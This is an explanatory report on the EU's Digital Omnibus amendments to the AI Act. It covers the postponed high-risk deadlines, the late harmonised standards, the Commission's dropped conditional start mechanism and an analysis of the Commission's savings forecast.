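# The EU Digital Omnibus of November 2025 and its revised AI Act deadlines

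## The AI Act's high-risk rules and the missing standards

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from 2 August 2028 for the other. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the rules was due to apply.

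The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and leaves most software alone. It also sets detailed requirements that high-risk AI systems must meet before companies may put them on the EU market. The regulation amending the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, began as a Commission proposal of 19 November 2025, part of a wider package that also covered data protection, data sharing and cybersecurity reporting. Much of the case for postponing the high-risk rules was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply did not exist yet.

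### Which systems are high-risk, and what their makers must do

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter, for example, is high-risk because of that use. The second is through Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass a third-party conformity assessment, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

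A provider may treat a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must then write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have a shorter list. The provider must:

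- run a risk management process over the whole life of the system (Article 9);
- govern its training and test data, which includes looking for biases (Article 10);
- write technical documentation and build the system so that it logs events (Articles 11 and 12);
- give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output (Article 13);
- design the system so that people can oversee it and step in (Article 14);
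- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

The provider also needs a quality management system (Article 17), meaning written procedures and named responsibilities for all of the above. It must complete a conformity assessment (Article 43) before sale, which for most Annex III systems it carries out itself.

Companies originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply for Annex III systems and until 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The new dates are sixteen and twelve months later, respectively, according to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a note by the law firm William Fry.

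### What a harmonised standard is for

As instructions to an engineer, these articles are thin. Article 10 requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", but a maker of CV-sorting software will find no method in the Act for working out how representative is enough. Harmonised standards fill that gap. They are European technical standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal, and they take shape in this order:

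1. The Commission sends a standardisation request, which names the legal requirements that the standards should cover. For the AI Act it named ten areas, which follow the provider's duties closely.
2. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC pass the work to a technical committee. Here that is JTC 21, whose experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
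3. Assessors check the draft against the law.
4. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which people and organisations across the member countries can comment, and the committee works through the comments.
5. National members hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard with an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act.
6. The Commission reviews the published text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

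A published standard has legal effect only once it is cited. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat a system that follows the standard as compliant unless they can prove otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof onto public authorities. The Commission's revised standardisation request limits the presumption to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". If a standard for quality management has been cited but none for data has, a firm that follows it is protected only on quality management.

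Following a standard is voluntary, and the legal duties apply whether or not one exists. Compliance without one is possible but more expensive and less certain, because a company has to interpret each article itself, choose its own tests and thresholds, record why they suffice and defend them if an authority disagrees. A provider of a biometric system must also hire a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved, instead of assessing itself, unless it has applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. Some product laws likewise let a manufacturer avoid the outside assessor by following harmonised standards throughout. Recital 20 of the adopted regulation confirms that this option remains open for products containing high-risk AI, but it is of little use while the AI standards are missing.

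As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications, which are its own technical rules and carry the same presumption of conformity. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if no citation is expected. The Commission can also issue guidelines, which carry no presumption. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, describes these as "not law" but as the interpretation market surveillance authorities will start from. By autumn 2025 the missed-deadline condition for common specifications appeared to be met. That November, the Commission responded mainly by proposing later dates, with the start depending on when standards and guidance were ready.

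### How the work fell behind

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. In May 2023, the Commission asked them to deliver the standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed that date. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and set a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed.

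Timing explains part of the delay. The request went out more than a year before the final text of the Act appeared in July 2024, so the drafters spent their first year writing to a law still under negotiation, and the later extension lasted only about two months. They also could not adopt the existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, because its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system in the Act, and the Commission asked for a new text. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin on JTC 21's work, reports that Commission officials at the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

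The newsletter's notes on individual drafts at least partly support that. The group on datasets was still working towards a first working draft and appealing for contributions. The risk management group was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The cybersecurity group was completely rewriting its text because the Commission had found that the draft would not qualify for citation. The cybersecurity group's problem was more a disagreement over what the law requires of a standard than a shortage of people.

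A month earlier, in October 2025, the standards bodies had taken emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. It also allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry went well. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry wait for the next version, so the first version that companies follow may contain faults that somebody has already pointed out. Even with these measures, CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available only by the fourth quarter of 2026, after the Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August.

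The Commission also missed its deadline. The Act required it to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). It released a draft on 19 May, ten and a half weeks before the original Annex III date. The draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on how to meet the duties was still to come. Companies subject to several EU laws also had to wait for guidelines on how the Act interacts with those laws, which the Commission, as of October 2025, planned to issue only from the third quarter of 2026.

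Delays by national governments were the third part of the problem. Each member state should have named the authorities that enforce the Act and those that approve assessors by 2 August 2025, when the chapters on governance and notified bodies began to apply. In recital 2 of the adopted regulation, the European Parliament and Council cite the late arrival of both frameworks, along with the late standards, as causes of "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". A provider that needs an outside assessment cannot get one in a country or sector with no approved assessor. As a stopgap, the regulation allows notified bodies approved under existing product laws to assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

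### The calls for a pause in 2025

Politicians and companies had been asking for more time since early summer 2025. In June Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, called for a pause and complained that the Act would take effect without common standards. On 3 July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter under the slogan "Stop the clock". They asked the Commission to delay key obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots and similar products) by two years, and to simplify the rules in the meantime. The next day a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause or grace period.

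In September, Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president who wrote an influential 2024 report on EU competitiveness, made a narrower request that the high-risk stage be paused until its drawbacks were better understood. By 10 October, LexisNexis' *EU Commission to publish AI Act guidance on interplay with GDPR* (2025) reported that the standards delays had strengthened calls to pause the high-risk duties.

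Kristersson's complaint was about the missing standards and would be resolved once they appeared. Draghi's was about the rules' effect on innovation, which no standard can settle, and the companies' letter raised both complaints. The November proposal to tie the start of the duties to the readiness of support measures addresses Kristersson's complaint fairly directly but does little about Draghi's. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun on schedule, on 2 August 2025.

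### Where the standards and guidelines stand in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the effect with the words "This standard changes everything", since according to the same announcement the standard mainly concerns Article 17, on how a provider organises itself. In October, the European Parliament's researchers found that the other standards, for the requirements on the system itself in Articles 9 to 15, were all still in development.

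The table compares the December 2025 plans with the latest recorded positions. Those positions come from catalogue entries, the enquiry draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, issued in July.

| Subject | Document | Plan in December 2025 | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|
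| Quality management | EN 18286 | Enquiry closes 22 January 2026 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft complete by mid-December | In enquiry, May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | New draft before Christmas | In enquiry from 7 May 2026, publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026, in one document with transparency and human oversight | Separate document, in enquiry from 28 May 2026, publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
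| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft by early 2026 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft by early 2026 | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry by February 2026 | In development, July 2026 |

The drafts had slipped further against older plans. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for enquiry, but the draft reached that stage more than eight months later. *prEN 18229-1*, which covers logging, had slipped by over fifteen months from its due date of 12 February 2025. Both drafts are also forecast to be published after the target of the fourth quarter of 2026.

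JTC 21's working methods have also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The classification guidelines are nearly finished. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, but had apparently not published it by early December. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission is also taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers of Annex III systems must complete before using them.

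The cybersecurity standard is forecast to come next, in January 2027, followed by the logging standard at the end of May. The Commission must then review each one. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the logging standard would be cited around the end of August 2027, leaving providers of Annex III systems about three months to apply it before their duties begin on 2 December.

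## How the proposed conditional deadline would have worked

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that companies had enough support to comply. The rules would apply by a fixed final date even without that confirmation. Much of the argument that followed was over a few words in one article. Parliament and Council later kept the final dates and dropped the condition.

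### What the Commission would have had to confirm

The proposal would have added a point (d) to Article 113, which sets the AI Act's dates of application. Under the text sent to the Council of the EU, three sections of Chapter III would all have applied only after a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III are available". These are Section 1 (classification rules), Section 2 (requirements on the system itself) and Section 3 (duties of providers and deployers).

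The article does not define "adequate measures". Recital 22, in the proposal's explanatory preamble, comes closest to a definition. It states that the measures "may include harmonised standards, common specifications, and Commission guidelines". The proposal is reproduced in Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), a circular from Estonia's Government Office. Because of the word "may", the Commission would not have needed all three. On a literal reading, it could arguably have started the countdown to the deadline with only its own guidelines and no standards.

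The proposal set no deadline for the Commission to assess the available tools, and it gave the standards bodies, the member states and Parliament no formal say in the decision. The Commission would have made a single decision for all of Chapter III, so it could not have started the quality management duties once their standard was ready while delaying the duties on training data.

### From the decision to the start date

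After the decision, providers and deployers of Annex III systems would have had 6 months before their duties began, and those of Annex I systems 12 months. If D is the date of the decision, the rule was:

- **Annex III start** = the earlier of D + 6 months and 2 December 2027
- **Annex I start** = the earlier of D + 12 months and 2 August 2028

Without a decision, the final dates applied.

If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 October 2026, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun on 1 April 2027, about eight months after the original date and eight months before the final one. The duties for Annex I systems would have begun on 1 October 2027, only two months after their original date.

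If the decision had come on 1 September 2027, adding 6 and 12 months would have given 1 March 2028 and 1 September 2028. Both fall after the final dates, so the final dates would have applied regardless of the decision.

To bring the duties forward, the Commission would have had to adopt its decision before 2 June 2027 for Annex III systems and before 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. A decision on or after those dates would have made no difference, because the duties would have applied from the final dates anyway.

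| Date of decision | Annex III duties begin | Annex I duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 (final date) | 2 June 2028 |
| 2 August 2027 | 2 December 2027 (final date) | 2 August 2028 (final date) |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (final date) | 2 August 2028 (final date) |

The standards timetable left little room for an early start. If CEN and CENELEC had met their target of late 2026 and the Commission had cited the last standard three months later, as it did with EN 18286, a decision could have followed around the end of March 2027. The duties would then have begun about two months before the final date for Annex III systems and four months before the final date for Annex I systems. On current forecasts, neither set of duties would have started early, because the Commission would cite the logging standard around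 the end of August 2027, after both cut-offs.

The Commission would hardly have used the mechanism if it had insisted on a full set of cited standards. It could have brought the duties forward substantially only by accepting something less, such as guidelines or common specifications. The missing definition of "adequate" could therefore have affected when the duties applied.

The longest possible delay was 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. *Digital Package*, the European Commission's question-and-answer page on the proposals, gives the same maximums. Summaries that give 17 months probably count August 2026 and December 2027 as full months. Those that give 24 months measure the Annex I delay from 2 August 2026 instead of 2 August 2027. Recital 22 may have caused that mistake, because it gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk duties without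 separating the two groups.

### The Commission's reasons

The Commission's first argument for changing the deadline was the cost of compliance. Its consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, and a call for evidence that autumn drew another 513. From these and a separate panel of small firms, it concluded that delays in issuing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies could make compliance much more expensive and slow innovation. In recital 22, it argued that the extra cost was too high to justify keeping the original date.

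Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that several business representatives among the respondents asked for a new timeline, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one. Small and medium-sized firms mostly wanted guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

Two days after publishing the proposal, the Commission presented it to national officials with slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). One slide attributes the new timeline to late standards, which cause legal uncertainty, and to delays in setting up national authorities, which hold up preparation. The condition fits the first reason better than the second, because recital 22 includes standards, specifications and guidelines among its examples of support measures, but not national authorities or approved assessors. The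 Commission could therefore have started the countdown to the deadlines while some countries still had no national authority or approved assessors.

The European Commission wanted the duties to start when standards were available, but it proposed final dates so that central rules of the Act would not "remain inapplicable for an indefinite period". It explained this in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a written reply to the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. Annex I systems got more time because the original Act had also given them more time. The gap between the two groups of systems shrank, however, from twelve months in the Act to eight at the final dates and six after a decision.

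The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options that it could usefully compare. This is hard to accept for the deadline, since an obvious alternative was to use the same two final dates without the condition. Niestadt points out that the Commission's rulebook for preparing legislation requires an assessment when there is a choice between policy options. In *Digital Omnibus proposals keep protections under GDPR and uphold the AI Act* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC also criticised the lack of evidence.

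### Objections to a conditional start

Some of the sharpest critics of the condition wanted the delay. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the mechanism "complex and arbitrary" in its *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (January 2026). It asked Parliament and Council to remove the condition and make 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 fixed dates.

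One complaint was that the Commission would have too much discretion. Because the proposal set no test for what counted as "adequate", a company could not have predicted a decision and would have struggled to challenge one. The Commission would also have been judging its own work, since it writes the guidelines and any common specifications.

The Commission could have made the rules apply before the final dates, but not after them. A loose test would have let it act on whatever combination of tools arrived first. This should reassure someone who fears endless postponement, but not a company that fears a decision made too early and with too little guidance.

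The countdown could have had a clearer trigger if it had started when the Commission cited a named list of standards in the Official Journal, which anyone can check. Some business groups wanted something close to this. According to Niestadt, SMEunited, which represents small firms, considered it necessary to link the start to harmonised standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for the duties to begin one year after the standards were in place.

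Companies also complained that the proposal gave them no date to plan by. BDI, the Federation of German Industries, wanted a fixed date instead of what it called a dual mechanism. The Society for Computers and Law's note *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. CCIA Europe considered six months too short for Annex III systems. In that time, a maker of CV-sorting software might have to study newly published standards, test its training data against them, rewrite its documentation and complete a conformity assessment.

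CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called the result for businesses "a moving target", because the Commission could bring the rules into force much earlier than the final dates. But the Commission could hardly have done so earlier than the original Act did. To start the Annex III duties before 2 August 2026, it would have needed to adopt its decision before 2 February, when the proposal was not yet law.

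The proposed condition would have given companies no more protection against late standards than a law containing only the two final dates. Those dates would have applied with or without standards, and the decision could only have started the duties earlier. The proposal therefore left in place the risk usually cited in favour of a condition, which is that a fixed date can arrive before the standards do, as was about to happen in August 2026. SMEunited's position rests on this reasonable worry.

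Fixed dates were therefore better for companies. The condition would mainly have benefited the people the rules are meant to protect, since they might have been protected sooner.

The Annex III duties would begin on their original date of 2 August 2026 unless Parliament and Council adopted the change before then. BDI's *digital fitness check* argued that the ordinary legislative procedure could not finish in time. It asked for a separate, faster law that would only postpone the dates, by 24 months. CCIA Europe wanted the dates handled separately if negotiations stalled. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), another technology industry association, argued in February that dealing with the timeline first would avoid a "compliance cliff" and relieve time pressure on the rest of the debate. BDI's prediction proved wrong, but these groups were right to worry, because the adopted regulation entered into force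 only six days before the deadline.

### Objections to any delay

Consumer groups objected to any delay, even one with a fixed date. In October 2025, before the proposal appeared, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv, 2025) opposed any "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act, listing delay among several changes that would keep consumers from exercising their rights. For someone whose job or loan application goes through an AI system, a later start means a longer wait for the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight.

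Large technology companies welcomed the delay, but so did the European AI Forum, whose president, Daniel Abbou, said it answered a long-standing demand. SMEunited also wanted standards and guidance to come before the duties. On the day of the proposal, BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, told Euronews (2025) that it amounted to "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", but that is too strong a description of the delay.

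The Commission replied that the proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it changed neither the scope of the rules nor the requirements for AI systems. This does not answer the complaint, since a requirement protects nobody until it applies. A better argument for waiting is that starting on time may deliver much less protection than the Act promises if companies do not know how to comply and some countries have no authority to check. Academics disagreed over how much weight to give this argument. According to Niestadt, Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, thought the extension reasonable, while the researcher Kamrul Faisal criticised the new deadlines and warned that the proposal as a whole could weaken safeguards.

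The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control. But they were "sincerely concerned" about fundamental rights, given how quickly AI is changing, and noted that a later start would also leave more existing systems outside the rules. They were more tentative about the condition, and wanted the legislators to examine whether a "moveable deadline" would undermine legal certainty.

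The EDPB and EDPS's most useful suggestion was that Parliament and Council consider keeping the original date for some of the high-risk duties, such as those on transparency, rather than postponing them all. For example, an employer that uses CV-sorting software must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision, which it can do without a technical standard. It does need to know whether the software is high-risk. The guidelines on that were also late, but the answer is usually clear for an ordinary recruitment tool. The case for postponing such duties was much weaker than the case for postponing the cybersecurity requirements, for example. In a press release the next day, EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged the legislators to keep any delay as short as possible.

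The last objection was that a delay would reward companies that prepared late. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (February 2026) argued that reopening the Act would undermine the compliance work that responsible businesses had already done. A provider that had hired staff and written its documentation for August 2026 had already paid for compliance, while a competitor that had waited could postpone that cost for more than a year.

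The companies that waited were not to blame for the missing standards, and those that prepared early may have to redo some of their work once the standards arrive. The condition would have made waiting riskier than it is under a fixed date, because a decision could have left providers of Annex III systems with six months to comply. That risk may not have created much pressure, though. Any company following the progress of the standards could see that an early decision was unlikely, and the risk would have ended for Annex III systems after 2 June 2027.

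None of this addresses how moving one deadline affects later ones. *The AI Omnibus*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch after Parliament and Council had reached their deal, warned that powerful companies could come to treat the implementation of a law as a second chance to weaken it. A company that has seen the August 2026 deadline move has some reason to wonder whether the December 2027 one will hold.

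## The savings forecast and what it rested on

Alongside the delay, the Commission forecast that its changes to the AI Act would save about €297.2 to €433.2 million. The proposal, as reproduced by Riigikantselei, gives no period for this range, but the Commission's accompanying analysis, *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), shows that the savings are yearly. People often confuse this range with three other figures from the same announcement.

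| Figure | What it covers | Yearly or total |
|---|---|---|
| €297.2–433.2 million | Changes to the AI Act | Yearly |
| "At least €225 million" | Part of the changes to the AI Act | Yearly |
| Up to €5 billion | Business savings from the changes to AI, data and cybersecurity rules together | Total to the end of 2029 |
| Up to €150 billion | European Business Wallets, a separate proposal for a digital company identity | Yearly, if all companies use them |

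The €5 billion consists of €1.336 billion a year for three years plus €1.044 billion in one-off savings. The European Commission described the whole amount as "one-off savings" on its question-and-answer page, although about four fifths of it recurs. The AI changes account for at most about a quarter of the total, while simpler rules on cookie banners account for almost half. A German AI Association statement on the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) nevertheless cites the €5 billion in support of the AI proposal alone.

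The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) lists the €150 billion, which is unrelated to the AI Act, as an additional saving.

The Commission's press release, reposted as CDE Almería's *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions*, attributes the €225 million in savings to simpler rules for smaller companies, such as lighter technical documentation. Eunews (2025) repeated this. In the staff document, however, lighter documentation saves only €2.5 million a year. It would benefit small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) but have fewer than 750 employees and meet a financial ceiling. The other €222.75 million almost certainly comes from dropping the duty on companies, including large ones, to ensure AI literacy, meaning that their staff understand AI well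 enough to work with it. The €225 million is therefore already part of the €297.2 to €433.2 million, and adding the two would count it twice.

### How the Commission calculated the AI savings

The Commission put a value on five measures. It had no reliable cost data for the others.

| Measure | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for the high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million in compliance and verification costs | €68–204 million |
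| No AI literacy duty on companies | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Lighter documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration of systems judged not high-risk | 1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 |
| More supervision by the Commission's AI Office | 62 fewer public posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

The AI literacy duty accounts for between half and three quarters of the total. The Commission started with the EU's 1.65 million companies with ten or more employees, of which 13.5% used AI. It then assumed that the duty cost each company using AI up to €1,000 a year on top of the training it would provide anyway.

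The evidence for the €1,000 figure is thin. It comes from a September 2025 survey of AI Pact companies, which had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Of the respondents, 36% put their extra yearly cost between zero and €10,000. The Commission reasoned that the true average was much lower because large companies were overrepresented, and settled on €1,000. Each €100 of error in that guess changes the forecast by about €22 million.

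The small mid-cap calculation seems to contain a mistake. The Commission counted 38,000 such companies and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the Act's requirements affect a tenth of the developers. Multiplying these numbers gives:

38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.10 ≈ 519 companies

The Commission's figure is 1,250 companies, roughly what the calculation gives without the 41%. With the 41% applied, 519 companies would each save €2,000 a year, together about €1 million instead of €2.5 million. The difference hardly affects the total, but the Commission also counted the 1,250 among the 8,250 companies it said would benefit from lighter rules. The other 7,000 are SMEs that would be allowed a simplified quality management system, for which the Commission calculated no saving.

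### Does a delay save money?

The Commission estimated that the postponement would save companies €68 to €204 million a year. This is the extra cost of complying without harmonised standards, which companies would avoid if the rules started after the standards were ready. It excludes the ordinary cost of compliance, much of which a delay only moves to later years.

The Commission took its starting figures from its original impact assessment for the AI Act. With standards in place, providers of high-risk systems would spend €100 to €500 million a year on compliance and about €100 million on verification. To estimate how much more they would spend without standards, the Commission used the AI Pact survey again. Of the respondents, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%; 13.33% expected a rise of 50 to 80%; and 26.67% expected a rise of 20 to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure.

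The staff document does not show how these answers produce an average of 34%, but the following calculation does:

(0.20 × 80) + (0.1333 × 65) + (0.2667 × 35) + (0.40 × 0) ≈ 34

The Commission's estimate uses the midpoint of each range, takes 80% for the highest group, and counts respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those respondents out raises the average expected increase to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million a year, so the estimate looks cautious on this point.

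The survey also had only 44 responses, and companies could choose which sections to answer. The percentages are consistent with 15 or 30 companies answering the question, which would mean that only 9 or 18 gave an estimate.

More seriously, the Commission treated this saving as permanent. Its total for 2029 counts the €204 million three times, or €612 million, although the proposal delayed the rules by 16 months at most. Once the standards exist, companies can use them with or without a delay, so most of the extra cost would have disappeared anyway. At the Commission's yearly rate, 16 months of savings comes to between €91 million and €272 million, and even that assumes the standards would have been missing for the whole period.

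Without the postponement, the yearly saving from the AI proposal falls to about €229 million, and 97% of that comes from the literacy duty.

### The AI Office's 53 posts

The proposal also created costs. It made the AI Office, the Commission department that already supervises general-purpose models, responsible for many AI systems built on those models and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that this would take 53 full-time posts, 50 for enforcement and 3 for an EU-level regulatory sandbox, where companies can test systems under supervision. It planned to fill 15 by redeploying staff, leaving 38 to find elsewhere. At the Commission's assumed €60,000 a year per post, all 53 would cost about €3.2 million a year and the 38 about €2.3 million.

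The forecast already deducts these costs, so subtracting them again would count them twice. The Commission assumed that national authorities would otherwise need 117 people for the same work, ten in each of ten countries and one in each of the other seventeen. It then subtracted 55 posts at EU level, though it gives the figure as 53 elsewhere in the same document, and arrived at a net saving of 62 posts.

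The forecast saving depends heavily on the assumption that ten countries would each need a team of ten. If they needed only five people each, the saving would fall from 62 posts to 12. Many member states had told the Commission they were short of money and specialists for this work, so some of the 117 posts might never have existed. The budget saving is therefore a weak reason for central supervision, though that may still be a good idea because one expert team can examine a system sold in all 27 countries.

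Fifty-three posts may also be too few. The Commission expected the AI Office to supervise at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 more embedded in platforms, plus hundreds of small ones. It warned that the spread of AI agents could push the number much higher.

### The missing impact assessment

A full impact assessment would have compared these savings with the costs of each change and with other ways of achieving the same aim. The Commission judged its changes too technical to need one. It offered the staff document as a reference for the debate and said that the document often built on the original impact assessment for the AI Act.

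That defence does not work for the literacy duty, which accounts for the largest saving in the AI forecast. Parliament and Council added the duty during negotiations on the original Act, so the first impact assessment did not cover it and no full assessment supported the forecast saving.

The most detailed criticism is in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank. It argues that the Commission counted savings but not costs, although its own guidance calls for both, and gives two convincing examples. Abolishing registration would save each company about €100, but could make it more expensive for authorities to find systems that their providers had wrongly classified as not high-risk. The Commission and member states could also hardly take over the promotion of AI literacy without spending money on it.

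The Centre overstates the point when it describes the staff document as limited to savings, because the European Commission also acknowledged in it that a later start could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. The Commission considered this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unfeasible or extremely costly. It did not try to estimate how many people would go without protection in the meantime, or what harm they might suffer.

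The Centre also sees a legal risk. The EU's Court of Justice does not always require a formal impact assessment, but legislators must have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The risk seems greater for the data protection changes in the wider package, which would alter people's rights permanently. Members of the Dutch parliament also raised the missing assessment for the AI proposal. In a reply recorded by the Eerste Kamer, the parliament's upper house, the Dutch government called for assessments of far-reaching changes to laws on fundamental rights and pointed to the data protection changes.

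The European Ombudsman has already examined similar complaints about three other cases in which the Commission skipped impact assessments and pleaded urgency. According to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately justified the urgency or properly documented its departures from its own rules. The Commission accepted that it must record and explain such departures in future.

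### The forecast and the adopted regulation

Most of the forecast depended on a measure that the European Parliament and Council later changed. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training. The adopted regulation instead keeps a weaker duty on companies. They no longer have to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, but they must still "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. The Commission and member states are to help them with training and information.

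Some of the forecast €222.75 million saving is therefore lost, but nobody has calculated how much. If the softer duty still costs each company €500 a year, the saving falls to about €111 million. The duty could well cost less than that, because companies had complained mainly that authorities could decide what level was "sufficient", and a company that already trains its staff may now have little more to do.

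The Commission had proposed to stop requiring providers to register a system listed in Annex III in the EU database if they judge it not to be high-risk. Parliament and Council kept the requirement but reduced the information that providers must submit. If this cuts the work from 2.5 hours to one, the yearly saving is about €89,000 instead of €148,500. Keeping the requirement therefore costs companies very little and lets authorities and the public see which providers have exempted themselves.

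The adopted regulation kept most of the relief proposed for small mid-caps. The proposal offered them simplified technical documentation, quality management suited to their size and special consideration when authorities set fines, and the regulation extends the Act's measures for smaller companies to them "where appropriate". Most of this saving should remain, although it was probably closer to €1 million than €2.5 million to begin with.

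The delay will now save companies the expected extra cost only if the standards, which were late before, are ready by the fixed dates. The adopted regulation also contains changes that the forecast did not cover. A narrower definition of "safety component" could reduce the number of high-risk systems, while a new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images will require some providers to pay for safeguards.

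The European Commission does not appear to have published a revised estimate. In June 2026, before the regulation was adopted, it put the savings from the whole package at €1.2 billion a year on its simplification page. In November it still gave that figure there and linked to the same staff document. The Commission probably used the lower estimate for the delay, since replacing €204 million with €68 million reduces the original €1.336 billion to €1.2 billion. The data and cybersecurity proposal, which accounts for most of the forecast savings, was still under negotiation.

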